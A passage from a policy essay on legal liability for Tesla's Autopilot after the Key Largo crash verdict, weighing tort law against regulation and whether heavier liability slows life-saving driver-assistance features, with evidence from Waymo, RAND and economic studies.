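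An investigator applying the method to the Key Largo crash would ask why Autopilot kept steering at 62 mph on an unsuitable road, what the car did after it detected the Tahoe, and why holding the wheel counted as paying attention. Those are the right questions, but the plaintiffs' experts asked most of them without a new framework. A map of causes also cannot replace missing records of who approved a design. The method may be more useful for systems that make long chains of decisions on their own, which are Mukherjee and Chang's main concern.

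In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators should usually leave new technology to general rules, such as those of tort law, because statutes written for a specific technology tend to rest on bad predictions, become outdated and favour the large companies that help to write them. Judges can adapt broad principles case by case.

The Key Largo verdict is good evidence for part of this argument, because the jury held both McGee and Tesla responsible without a new law. It judged a neural network under rules from the era of lawsuits over asbestos and exploding fuel tanks. Senate Bill 1616 also illustrates the worry about industry influence.

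Existing law looks worse from a victim's point of view. More than seven years after the Key Largo crash, Angulo and the Benavides family were still waiting for the outcome of Tesla's appeal. Few families can find lawyers willing to finance a case for that long. A court also judges one crash at a time and cannot order Tesla to change two million cars. Tort law can therefore determine who was responsible, but insurance is also needed to pay people promptly, and regulators are needed to prevent further deaths.

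### Does heavier liability cost lives?

The most serious objection to making companies pay more is that they might delay features that save lives. Florida, Alabama and Georgia made this argument in their brief supporting Tesla's appeal. Electrek, which wants the verdict to stand, acknowledged that it has "a real academic pedigree".

Research on other industries suggests that liability can encourage safety improvements as well as deter new products, and that the size and predictability of the cost matter a great deal. The economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that higher liability costs generally went with more research spending by American manufacturers, but that very high costs went with less. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo reported that patents for medical implants fell by about a third after suppliers of implant materials became afraid of lawsuits. In a different study,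 they found that limiting doctors' liability reduced innovation in medical devices, probably because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment.

NHTSA linked 14 deaths to foreseeable misuse of Autopilot, and Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars. If each death had cost Tesla the $42.57 million in compensation that it owes in the Key Largo case, the total would be roughly $290 per car, which would hardly have made the feature impossible to sell. If each had also brought $200 million in punitive damages, the total would be nearly $1,700 per car, which might have changed the company's plans. This rough estimate leaves out legal costs and injured survivors, and most juries would award less. Still, the objection is much stronger against repeated punitive awards than against ordinary compensation.

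It also depends on whether the delayed feature saves lives. In a 2017 study for RAND, a research organisation, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled introducing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers. In most of their scenarios, this saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect cars. Their conclusion assumes that someone has established that the cars are safer.

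The best evidence of that comes from Waymo, whose driverless taxis have no human supervisor. A 2025 study by Waymo researchers covered 56.7 million miles and found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than a comparable human benchmark, and 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Reductions this large are hard to dismiss, even though the company has an interest in the result, the distance was too short to measure deaths reliably, and the London Assembly Transport Committee doubted that results from American cities would carry over to London's more complicated streets.

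Waymo's growth weakens the claim that holding companies responsible stops progress. Its cars have no driver to blame, so the company has always had to expect claims over their mistakes, and it has continued to expand. But its parent, Alphabet, is unusually rich, and a smaller company might have given up.

The evidence for Level 2 is much weaker. Tesla has published figures suggesting that cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) travel several times as far between major collisions as the average American driver. But this comparison has much the same weaknesses as the one Musk made for Autopilot in 2016, and it measures the car and driver together, on trips where drivers chose to use the software. Electrek reports that NHTSA has escalated an investigation into how the system handles poor visibility, covering 3.2 million vehicles.

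The insurance data on other makers' Level 2 features showed little clear benefit beyond emergency braking. A company could therefore delay lane centring, or keep it off unsuitable roads, without giving up emergency braking, which has the best safety record. The objection deserves more weight when someone sues because emergency braking failed to prevent a crash, since a maker might respond by making the system brake too readily or by leaving out a function that works most of the time. It deserves very little weight against geofencing, which leaves drivers to steer on roads the feature was not built for.
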